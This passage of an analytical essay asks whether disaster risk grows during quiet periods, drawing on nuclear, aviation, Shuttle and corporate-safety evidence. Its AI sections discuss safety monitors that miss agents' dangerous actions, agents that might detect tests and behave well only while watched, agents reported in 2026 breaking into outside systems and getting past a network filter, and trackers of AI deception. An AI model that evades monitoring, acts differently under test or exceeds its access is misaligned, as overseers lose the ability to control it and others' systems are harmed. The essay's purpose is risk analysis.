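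The last column is calculated from the 2011 rates with the Poisson formula, assuming 433 reactors. For the same accident history, the estimated chance of another melt within a year ranges from 1.4% to 57%, mostly because the models make different assumptions about old accidents.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the fourth model. A statistical test firmly rejects ω = 1, and they conclude that nuclear accidents are not independent, which would rule out the other three models. The test does not establish this, because they ran it without a time trend. A steadily falling rate would also make recent years more informative than old ones, even if accidents were independent. The test is good evidence against a constant rate but hardly any against the third model.

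The result also depends on how serious an event must be to count as an accident. With a longer list that included less serious accidents, ω fell to 0.684, while the researchers expected independence to hold for accidents that released large amounts of radiation. *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014), the journal version of the work, compares three definitions of an accident and again finds that independence did not hold when less serious events were included.

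The fifteen years after Fukushima provide a rough test of these estimates. No power reactor melted down in that time, over roughly 6,000 reactor-years. The chance of no meltdowns would have been only 2% if the rate were one per 1,500 reactor-years, and 83% if it were one per 31,000. The fourth model is harder to judge because its estimate falls quickly with each quiet year, but it gave better than even odds of a meltdown in the first twelve months. The record therefore favors a falling rate, or at least a lower rate than the list of ten meltdowns implies.

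### How many melts, and compared with what?

The list of ten is disputed. It includes two small experimental reactors, a sodium-cooled one in California and another in Idaho. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, call it "improper and misleading" to count such facilities. The list also includes a 1989 melt at Greifswald in East Germany, where they report that some fuel elements overheated but did not melt. That leaves three core damage accidents at commercial plants: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl and Fukushima. In a few other accidents, less than 1% of the core melted.

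Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count four melts in 14,766 reactor-years because they include a 1967 accident in a Scottish power reactor. They estimate one melt per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. At their central rate, the chance of fifteen years without a melt after Fukushima would have been about 20%, so a gap of that length is unremarkable. At the other extreme, Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, counts each Fukushima reactor separately and gets eleven melts, or one per 1,300 reactor-years.

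Counting Fukushima's three wrecked reactors separately makes sense for an insurer who has to pay for each one, but less sense for forecasting, since one tsunami caused all three accidents. Two months after the disaster, a French newspaper published a calculation that divided four reactor explosions, three of them at Fukushima, by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years. The result was 1.22, and the article called an accident in Europe a statistical certainty. But 1.22 is the expected number of accidents, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.22), or 70%. Counting Fukushima as one accident lowers that chance to 46%.

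All of these rates are well above what engineers had calculated. They used probabilistic risk assessment, in which they listed every sequence of faults they could think of that ends in a melt, multiplied the estimated probabilities of the steps in each sequence, and added up the results. A 2008 industry report gave a rate of about one melt in 50,000 reactor-years for American plants. At that rate, the chance of three or more melts in 15,000 reactor-years is about 0.4%. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) used Bayesian methods to compare the industry's figures with the accident record more fully, and concluded that the record rules them out with very high confidence, for any reasonable assumption about how safety standards varied over time and between regions.

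The industry's older estimates fit the accident record better. International guidelines set a target of no more than one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, and at that rate the chance of three or more core melts would have been 19%. The comparison also makes the 2008 figure look a little worse than it should, because that figure describes modern American plants, not plants worldwide since the 1950s.

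Still, the calculations left things out. Lévêque notes that safety studies generally assumed that power would return within 24 hours, but Fukushima Daiichi went without it for eleven days. A Japanese institute had estimated the yearly chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 there at less than 2 in 100,000. Historical research has found six such earthquakes on that coast since the year 869, or about one every 190 years, which is more than 200 times the estimated rate. With an average gap that long, the quiet decades that the plant's operator had experienced provided very little evidence about the risk.

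### Fewer accidents, worse disasters

Because core melts are so rare, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied 174 accidents that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage anywhere in the civil nuclear industry, from mines to power plants. They measured each accident by its total cost, counting each death as $6 million. They calculated accident rates using only events that cost at least $20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported.

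Measured by the number of these costly events per reactor, the nuclear industry learned from its accidents. The rate fell from the 1970s onwards, dropped sharply after Chernobyl, and then stayed roughly flat at 0.002 to 0.003 events per plant per year, or about one a year worldwide.

The sizes changed as well, apparently soon after Three Mile Island. Before 1980 the median event above the threshold cost $283 million, and afterwards it cost $77 million. But the largest events grew larger. The later data fit a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event above the threshold costs more than x million dollars is

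P(cost > x) = (x/20)^(−0.55).

On this formula, 12% of the events cost more than $1 billion and 0.9% cost more than $100 billion. Each tenfold increase in cost makes an event only about three and a half times rarer. With an exponent below 1, the theoretical average cost is infinite, so the average in any real record depends almost entirely on the biggest event so far. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage in the data.

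A long period with fewer accidents did not mean the worst case had become smaller. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety systems can suppress moderate accidents without preventing rare runaway ones. An analyst who only counted incidents would have reported a sharp drop after Chernobyl and then a low, stable rate for over twenty years, up to the most expensive accident in the industry's history.

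The evidence for the heavier tail is weaker than the evidence for the falling rate. It comes from 59 events since 1980, dominated by Chernobyl and Fukushima. The test that showed a difference between the two periods is most sensitive to the middle of a distribution, so it is better evidence for the lower median than for the heavier tail. The three researchers acknowledge that the lower median may partly reflect better reporting of small events.

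Their forecasts also changed quickly. In 2015 they gave even odds of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), which covered 216 events and reported a slightly higher rate of 0.0025 to 0.0035, put the period at 60 to 150 years.

Rose and Sweeting tested whether the nuclear industry learned from experience, and their result depended on which list of accidents they used. In Sovacool's data, an earlier version of the same collection, the accident rate fell from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. In a smaller list from The Guardian, it stayed at about 0.001 throughout. Even in Sovacool's data, the accident rate fell by a factor of only 2.5 while operating experience grew more than 150-fold.

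They also found that the United States had 54 of the accidents in Sovacool's data, but would have had about 15 at the rate in other countries. Either American reactors fail more often or American journalists and regulators report more of the accidents, and the data can't show which. Wheatley and Sornette later helped build the 2018 database, which has about 900 events and, according to its description, is much higher in quality than Sovacool's.

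### Sixteen years without a major US airline crash

Aviation has the clearest record of a falling hazard. Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures it as the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will die on it. According to *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, from MIT News, that chance fell worldwide from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, roughly halving every nine years. In between, it was one in 750,000 in 1978–87, one in 1.3 million in 1988–97, one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and one in 7.9 million in 2008–17, according to figures MIT News took from Agence France-Presse.

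With a decline like that, we should expect the gaps between disasters to lengthen. The risk of a crash has fallen over time rather than risen as each gap went on. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. No US airline had another crash on that scale until 29 January 2025, when an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67.

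The length of the gap depends on the threshold for counting an accident. One passenger died on a Southwest Airlines flight in 2018 after an engine broke apart, and another died in 2019 when a small airliner overran a runway in Alaska. It had been almost sixteen years since the last major crash, but only a little over five since the last passenger death in a US airline accident.

If US airlines made about nine million flights a year, the period without a major crash covered about 140 million flights, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the crash rate of one in about 48 million flights. This is strong evidence about the average flight but much weaker evidence about any particular location, because the average can be very safe even if a few locations are dangerous.

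Reagan National was one of those places. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, reported in March 2025 on the 944,179 commercial flights that took off or landed there between October 2021 and December 2024. On 15,214 occasions, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, about one every two weeks, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

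Many of the 15,214 encounters were legal, which was part of the problem. A helicopter route ran along the river under the approach to one of the runways, and a helicopter at the highest permitted altitude could pass about 75 feet below a landing plane. Pilots were supposed to see one another and keep clear.

No collision occurred in those 39 months. By the rule of three, that record alone could not rule out a collision rate of one in 315,000 flights, or nearly one a year at that airport. The near misses were far more informative. If one in 200 of the closest near misses would normally end in a collision, the airport should expect a collision about every eight years. Nobody knows the true fraction, but the 85 cases were a good reason to try to find out. The Federal Aviation Administration already had the data and had not acted on the pattern.

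### The Space Shuttle's first flights

The Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. It then flew 87 more times safely before Columbia was lost in February 2003. Both runs of safe flights encouraged people to trust the vehicle, but neither was strong evidence of safety. At the 95% level, 24 safe flights are compatible with a risk as high as about one in eight per flight, and 87 with a risk as high as about one in 29.

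Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA managers had put the risk of losing a Shuttle at one in 100,000 per launch, while working engineers had put it nearer one in 100. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

As the Shuttle program was ending, NASA's safety analysts recalculated the risk of its earlier flights. They took a detailed risk model of the late Shuttle and undid the design changes step by step. They estimated the risk at about one in ten for the first flights and about one in 90 for the last, which meant that even the engineers whom Feynman interviewed had been too optimistic.

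If the Space Shuttle's early risk was one in ten per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only 8%. NASA had been lucky, although its record looked like evidence of competence. The risk was highest at the beginning, when the record was shortest, and fell as engineers corrected faults, some of which they took seriously only after a disaster. If the risk was one in 50 for each of the 88 flights after Challenger, up to and including Columbia's last, the chance of at least one loss was 83%, however the losses were spaced. Columbia was not lost because a disaster was due after 17 years.

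These are model results, and NASA's analysts built their model with hindsight. In 2010 they knew about the rubber O-rings that failed on Challenger and the foam that fatally damaged Columbia, so they almost certainly included both, but the model might still omit faults that had never caused a disaster.

But engineers already had a warning. After seven earlier flights, they had found heat damage to the O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, later used data from 23 flights to relate this damage to temperature. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic failure at 31°F, the temperature at which Challenger launched, and about 2% at 60°F. The O-ring damage from those flights indicated that cold launches were riskier, which a count of safe flights could not show.

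### Measuring how close a near miss came

The Washington near misses and the damaged O-rings were precursors, partial failures that could have become major accidents if further safeguards had failed. Since 1979 the NRC has run a program that estimates how likely nuclear precursors were to end with the core overheating. Its analysts assume that whatever broke stays broken, then use a risk model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

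Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The second works and nothing happens. The analysts want to know how likely a different ending was. If the second generator fails on 3% of attempts, a steam-driven cooling pump fails on 5%, and the staff have a 20% chance of not restoring power in time, then

0.03 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0003.

The event had a 3 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage. The NRC classes an event as a precursor if that chance is above 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is above 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel and left only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

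An earlier warning came from the same plant in 1977, when a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence of events melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of the accident rate that doesn't need any accidents:

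λ ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / reactor-years.

If 100 reactors run for ten years without a meltdown, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below one per 333 reactor-years. If the regulator also recorded 50 precursors, with an average probability of 0.001 of leading to a meltdown, the probabilities sum to 0.05 and the estimated rate is one per 20,000 reactor-years. If the sum in the next decade is 0.2, the estimated risk has quadrupled, although neither decade had a meltdown. Summing precursor probabilities is the only method considered so far that can show the hazard rising during a period without disasters.

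Precursor analysis has a serious weakness, because the probability assigned to each precursor comes from the kind of risk model that underestimated the frequency of core melts. According to Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 30% of the non-negligible precursors in the United States between 2000 and 2010 involved events that the plants' risk assessments had not captured. These omissions are troubling for the models, but they are also a good reason to study precursors, since engineers can learn from each unexpected event about a sequence they had overlooked.

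Poor measures of severity can also obscure precursors. The International Nuclear Event Scale runs from 0 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the last. A near miss can score no higher than 3, however close it came to disaster. If the score reflected risk, a failure with a one-in-ten chance of becoming another Chernobyl would score 6. Measuring severity by cost also understates near misses, because they usually cost very little.

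A list of accidents would omit the near-disaster at Fukushima Daini, a plant about ten kilometers from Daiichi. The same tsunami flooded both plants in 2011, but Daini kept one external power line, its staff managed the emergency well, and all four of its reactors avoided meltdown. A precursor analysis would record how close the plant came to disaster.

### Which of these lessons apply to AI?

Nuclear reactors run for decades, so last year's operating record is mostly evidence about the reactors running today. Even so, the choice of how fast to discount old accidents changed the estimated accident rate by a factor of sixty. An analyst of AI incidents would have to make the same choice with a shorter record and models that last only months. A weighting like ω = 0.814 a year probably discounts old incidents far too slowly for AI, but a much faster discount would leave almost no data.

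Barnett could calculate his rates because airlines count boardings, and the nuclear rates come from public data about when each reactor ran. Without similar figures for AI agents, a fall in reported incidents could mean that systems are safer or that people are using the dangerous ones less. Analysts would also need separate exposure figures for each setting. The national airline average hid the risk on one river route in Washington, and an average across all agent work, much of it harmless, could hide the risk from a small number of agents with access to hospital systems or power grids.

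Incident reporting in the older industries is worse than commonly believed. American nuclear plants must report failures to the regulator, and Rose and Sweeting cite more than 6,600 such reports between 1990 and 1992, along with 107 about significant events. International reporting is much worse, because although countries must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency about events at level 2 or above, the public can see those reports for only twelve months. The EU and California laws on AI incidents have a different gap, because their definitions don't cover near misses in general.

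The precursor method could transfer fairly well to AI. If a permission check stops an AI agent from deleting a company's backups, for example, an analyst could ask how often that check fails and what would have happened if it had failed this time. Developers can measure some of these probabilities directly by planting dangerous actions and counting how many their safeguards catch, which nuclear engineers can't do with a real reactor core.

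The multiplication is less safe, because it works only if each probability takes account of what has already failed. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled several backup systems at once, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have badly understated the risk. Suppose an automatic monitor misses 2% of an agent's dangerous actions and a human reviewer misses 5%. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past both. If the reviewer reads only the monitor's summary, everything the monitor misses gets through, which is one in 50. An agent and its monitor may also run on the same model and share the same blind spots. And a capable agent, unlike a pump in a nuclear plant, might detect tests and behave well during them, in which case the planted actions would give the developer a miss rate that is too low.

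## Experiments and case studies: do people take more risk after a quiet spell?

Safeguards work only if people maintain them, read their warnings and act on what they read. If people do less of this the longer nothing goes wrong, the risk of an incident rises with the time since the last one. Simon Willison suspects that programmers who let coding agents run freely on their computers become less careful in this way. This decline in care is probably the best argument for calling an AI disaster overdue, because it doesn't require anything in the models to wear out.

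### Near misses that pass for successes

Much of the experimental evidence comes from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University, who study near misses, events in which chance helped to avert a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and only failure led to a significantly different rating.

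Other participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided for themselves whether to keep driving in conditions that could wreck its wheels. In one version, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People who knew about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option.

They felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules, so one can change without the other. If that is right, a company's official risk assessment could stay the same through a quiet year while its staff took more risks.

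Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from taking more risk after a near miss. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a study conducted with Matthew Cronin in which both members of the public and professional risk analysts chose less flood insurance if they had escaped a flood by luck, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

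Whether a near miss makes people less careful depends on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios such as a storm approaching an oil rig. They distinguish near misses that look like proof of resilience ("the system coped") from those that look like proof of vulnerability ("we were lucky"). The first kind makes people less careful. The second leaves them about as careful as people who have heard of no near miss at all, according to the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014).

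In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) investigated why people take fewer precautions after a harmless near miss. Participants who read about a past hurricane that had done no damage took fewer precautions than those who read nothing about past storms or who read about a near miss with obvious bad effects. Appetite for risk was the same in every group, but general optimism was higher after the harmless near miss, and this accounted for some of the difference in precautions.

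These experiments show that harmless escapes can make people take more risk, but they don't test the effect of time passing. Participants read a paragraph and made a choice a few minutes later, rather than living through years without an incident. A period with no near misses at all might also affect people differently.

Studies of attention come closer to testing the effect of a quiet spell. When volunteers watch dashcam clips and report hazards, they miss more than twice as large a share of the hazards when these appear in 4% of clips as when they appear in half. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* extends this finding to the most dangerous events. People noticed those more readily than mild ones, but still reported them less often when hazards were rare. The effect was much smaller when viewers got no feedback on their answers. This is a concern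 for people who approve an AI agent's actions, since nearly all of those actions are harmless. But the effect depends on how rare hazards are, so a reviewer's attention might fall within the first hour and then stay at the same low level for years.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory points the other way. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reports a survey of agricultural students in Ireland. Of the 106 students who had had a close call on a farm in the past year, 78% to 91% rated the risk as high, depending on the type of hazard. Students who do the most dangerous work would have both more close calls and better reasons to worry, so the survey can't show that the close calls made them more careful. Dillon's discussion on PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disasters, mentions a 1998 study of hurricane evacuations that found no "cry wolf" effect, in which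 false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings.

### When reassurance is reasonable

People who relax after a near miss may be learning from experience. Sandman points out that it depends on what they already know. If m is the number of close calls a year and p is the chance that a close call ends in an accident, the accident rate is

λ = m × p.

Suppose a safety engineer and a new worker both start by expecting one close call a year, with a 10% chance that it ends in an accident, or 0.1 accidents a year. Five close calls then happen in a year, all harmless. If both give their first guess about the yearly number of close calls the same weight as one year's data, they now expect three a year.

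The engineer and the worker both reason correctly from the same five events, but they reach different estimates of the accident rate. The engineer knows from long records that p is 10%, so her estimate triples to 0.3 a year. The worker had only guessed p, and he gave his guess about as much weight as one previous case. After five harmless outcomes, his estimate of p falls to 1.7%, and his estimate of the accident rate halves to 0.05 a year.

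This is why it matters that Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups the failure data. Participants who believed the data should hardly have changed their decision after a few lucky escapes. A user of a new AI agent is closer to the worker's position, because nobody has published reliable figures for p. After a hundred harmless mistakes, the user has some reason to feel safer, at least until a new model with a different p replaces the current one.

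Sandman also thinks safety professionals make the opposite error, taking a run of near misses to mean that the organization is "overdue" for an accident. Hindsight contributes to this error. After a tank explodes, investigators search its history for near misses and usually find some, but few people check whether the tanks that didn't explode had just as many.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

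The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how caution wears away in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), calling the process the normalization of deviance. In a passage quoted in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, she explains that people become so used to a deviant practice "that they don't consider it as deviant", even though it breaks their own safety rules and outsiders can see that it does.

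The designers of the Shuttle's booster rockets expected no heat damage to the O-rings. Engineers found some after the second flight, in 1981. They investigated, worked out an explanation, judged that the remaining margin was adequate and formally accepted the risk. The Shuttle flew again without harm. When damage recurred, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design expectation of none.

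By 1985 the damage was worse. NASA formally restricted launches because of it, then waived the restriction flight after flight. Richard Feynman found that managers credited the seals with a safety factor of three because one ring had burned only a third of the way through. He objected that the rings were never supposed to burn at all, so any burning meant something was wrong.

In Vaughan's account, the managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, under which each harmless flight became grounds for approving the next. She did not think they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

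Pilots can become careless in the same way. A 2014 crash in Massachusetts prompted Schneier's post. The crew of a Gulfstream jet had tried to take off with the flight controls locked. Federal investigators found that the same pilots had skipped the full check of the controls before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs.

Vaughan's account explains persuasively how people come to tolerate a known fault, but it gives weaker support to the idea that quiet time raises the hazard. Engineers kept finding damage to the O-rings, so this was not a quiet period. People became more accepting of the damage each time a damaged seal did no harm, however many months passed between flights. According to NASA's later risk estimates, the Shuttle was already extremely dangerous on its first flights, so tolerating the damage may have kept the hazard high rather than raised it.

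Vaughan also studied a program that ended in disaster. Engineers elsewhere must have accepted worrying faults for decades without a disaster, but few people write books about those cases.

A calmer record can also mean that people are reporting fewer of the problems that occur. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen and others on anomalies during two decades of unmanned NASA missions. Staff were less likely to report an anomaly as a near miss in periods when NASA put less emphasis on safety. A count of reported precursors can therefore fall while risk rises. If staff report eight of ten precursors one year, then grow careless and report four of fifteen the next, the count halves even though the actual number of precursors has risen by half.

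### Learning and forgetting after serious errors

If caution fades with time, companies should be most careful just after a disaster and then slowly return to their old habits. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) tested this idea in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. They argue that a serious error pushes a company towards safety and away from its other goals, such as efficiency or innovation, and that the company returns to those goals as the effect of the error weakens.

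Their data cover 146 pharmaceutical companies from 1997 to 2004. One of the three researchers writes in Avnet's *Never Again…* that about a third of the companies had a serious drug error in that time. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, ran more drug tests and published more of the results. These effects later faded.

OHS Insider's *Why do big companies continue to make the same safety mistakes* lists staff turnover, complacency after a long spell without errors, reorganizations and pressure from investors as possible reasons for the fading. Francisco Polidoro, one of the researchers, adds in Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* that the press loses interest and that early success in preventing a repeat creates a false sense of security.

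Turnover alone could greatly reduce the share of a company's staff who remember its last accident. If 15% of staff leave each year, 44% of those present at the accident remain after five years and 20% after ten. In a fast-growing company, the share falls sooner. If headcount doubles every year, people who were present at the last accident make up at most an eighth of the staff three years later, even if none of them leaves.

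A simple formula describes a hazard that drops after an accident and recovers as people forget:

h(t) = h₁ − (h₁ − h₀) e^(−t/τ)

where h₀ is the hazard just after the accident, h₁ is the level it returns to and τ sets the speed of forgetting. With h₀ = 0.05 a year, h₁ = 0.25 and τ = 3 years, the hazard is 0.11 after one quiet year, 0.18 after three and 0.24 after ten. The second decade adds less than 0.01. Forgetting can therefore make the third quiet year much more dangerous than the first, but it can't make the danger grow forever, because people can't forget more than they learned.

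The speed of the original response may matter too. The theoretical study *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* found that delays in responding to one error change how well an organization learns in later cycles.

The drug-company study is good evidence that priorities shift after an error and later shift back. It is much less certain that forgetting then causes the next error. Patents and trials measure what a company works on, not how likely its drugs are to hurt someone, and a drug that causes harm this year may have gone through its trials five years ago. The drop in patents could also have happened because companies facing lawsuits over failed drugs had less money for research. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) extends these cycles to organizations "across all industries," although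 the study covered only 146 drug makers.

Polidoro says in Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* that "A period of no serious errors is not justification for weakening focus on safety". This is correct whenever the safety work produced the calm. Suppose a plant's hazard is 0.05 a year with regular inspections and 0.5 without them. With inspections, the plant has a 61% chance of going ten years without an incident, but managers can't learn from those years what the hazard would be without inspections. If they cancel the inspections because nothing has happened, the hazard rises tenfold.

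### Calm markets and banking crises

The largest body of data on calm and risk-taking comes from finance. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that stability is destabilizing because people lend and borrow more when times are good. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) tested this using stock-market volatility, a measure of how much prices fluctuate, in 60 countries over up to 211 years.

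They compared each country's volatility with its own long-run trend. The level of volatility did not predict banking crises, but long spells of unusually low volatility did. The effect was largest when the calm lasted five years. For each 1% that volatility was below trend over those years, the probability of a crisis was about 1% higher. Credit grew during the calm spells, as Minsky's theory implies.

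Debt can build up measurably while nothing goes wrong, and it makes the eventual failure worse. The "overdue" argument usually lacks anything comparable. Banks also have a mechanical reason to take more risk in calm markets, because many set their limits with models that use recent volatility. When prices become steadier, the models show less risk and allow more borrowing.

But these results are about low volatility, not time since the last crisis. A country can have turbulent markets decades after its last banking crisis, or calm ones only a few years after. Low interest rates could also produce both calm markets and heavy borrowing, in which case the calm would be a sign of the danger but not its cause. An AI counterpart to this study would need to measure what builds up, such as the number of systems that agents can change without approval, instead of counting quiet months.

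### Organizations that keep the lesson

Other studies found lasting improvement. Madsen (2009) found that American coal mining companies learned from their own disasters, and from those of other companies, how to prevent later ones. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organizations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

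Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley that used data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline with its own past. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. The researchers also warn, in a Georgetown University release, that apparent success tends to "breed complacency" by leading managers to settle into routines and stop looking for improvements.

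These findings are compatible with those on drug companies. Lessons can fade, even if slowly, but a crash also leads to changes that don't depend on memory, such as redesigned parts and mandatory checklists. Commercial flying became much safer over decades in which accidents grew rarer, so any complacency must have added less risk than the improvements removed. The ignored near misses over Washington suggest there was some complacency.

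Lessons may not last as long at an AI company as they do in aviation. A rule in an aircraft manual stays in force for as long as the aircraft flies, but a safeguard built for one AI model may need to be rebuilt for the next, by people who may not have been there when the first one proved necessary.

### Separating elapsed time from everything else

Suppose an analyst has monthly records of serious failures from many AI companies. She wants to know whether quiet time raises the hazard after allowing for everything else that changes. A reasonable starting model is

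log h = company + month + log(exposure) + a × (age of the model) + b × (pressure from rivals) + d × (time since the company's last serious failure).

The company term controls for permanent differences in care between companies. The month term controls for whatever affects the whole industry, including general growth in capability. The coefficient d measures the effect of quiet time itself, with zero meaning no effect. If time is measured in years and d is 0.2, each quiet year raises the hazard by 22%, all else equal.

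Estimating d is difficult. For a company that has never had a serious failure, the elapsed interval, the calendar date and the company's age all increase at the same rate, so no amount of data from such companies can separate their effects. All the information about d comes from companies that have had a failure, because only their elapsed interval resets to zero. But a serious failure also brings lawsuits, regulators and new managers, any of which could change the hazard.

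Analysts could isolate the effect of a disaster by comparing companies that differed mainly in luck. Suppose the same kind of agent error deletes customers' data at one company but does no harm at another, which happened to have made a backup that morning. The two companies were equally careless, so if their safety records later diverge, the disaster is probably the reason. Collecting such pairs would require companies to record the harmless cases as thoroughly as the harmful ones.

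An experiment would be quicker than waiting for real disasters. A company could randomly assign the people who review its AI agents' actions to see a planted fault after either a short or a long run of clean work. If reviewers miss 5% of faults after a short run and 10% after a long one, about 430 planted faults in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. A large company could do this in a few weeks. The experiment would measure the effect of calm directly, but only for one form of complacency and over days instead of years.

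### AI developers in 2026

Anthropic was one of two AI companies that changed their safety policies in opposite directions within a few months. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Not every change weakened the policy, since the new version also introduced regular risk reports and public plans for safety work.

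In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on July 20. According to Axios, it announced on August 18 that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, 39 days after the discovery. Six days after that run restarted, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

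On August 31, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company even if its rivals did not.

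OpenAI's second pause went further. By September 25 it had said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got past a network filter five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to the summer's incidents. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a report that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

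These events look like the cycle that Haunschild and colleagues describe. Anthropic loosened a commitment before the serious incidents came to light, both companies put safety ahead of new products afterwards, and OpenAI resumed releases within weeks. But competition is a simpler explanation for Anthropic's February decision. A company that fears falling behind would want to drop a promise to pause however long ago its last serious incident was. Anthropic also had no earlier disaster that its staff could have forgotten.

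The short pauses are just as ambiguous. OpenAI may have restarted because the memory of July was fading, because its engineers had fixed the problem or because the delay was expensive. We can't tell which from two companies acting in the same months under the same public pressure. It would be better evidence of forgetting if, during a later quiet spell, a company dropped the controls it adopted after July even though its rivals were no closer and nobody had shown that the controls were no longer needed.

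## Counts of AI incidents and the forecasts built on them

An analyst would need a record of AI companies' serious failures to test whether the companies become more dangerous the longer they go without one. The public has only a handful of AI incident trackers, and nearly all the incidents they count are small. Their totals have risen steeply, but this is not reliable evidence that a major incident is getting closer, because the number of incidents that people report and editors find can grow much faster or more slowly than the hazard.

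### How the trackers find their cases

The AI Incident Database covers real-world harms and near harms from AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event under one numbered incident. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports 233 recorded incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%.

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors. The news service Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Two OpenAI language models then sort the AI stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and a third checks whether each new case matches an earlier one. The monitor's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

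The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the database's cases by type of risk, cause and severity. It adds no new cases, so a trend that appears in both the tracker and the database is only one piece of evidence.

The Loss of Control Observatory looks only for events in which an AI system deceives its user or acts against instructions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Observatory's software searches X for posts that mention AI, use words suggesting deception or alarm, and include an image or a link to a conversation. Between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026, it collected 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6,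 scored these from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

| Tracker | Where the cases come from | Latest series |
|---|---|---|
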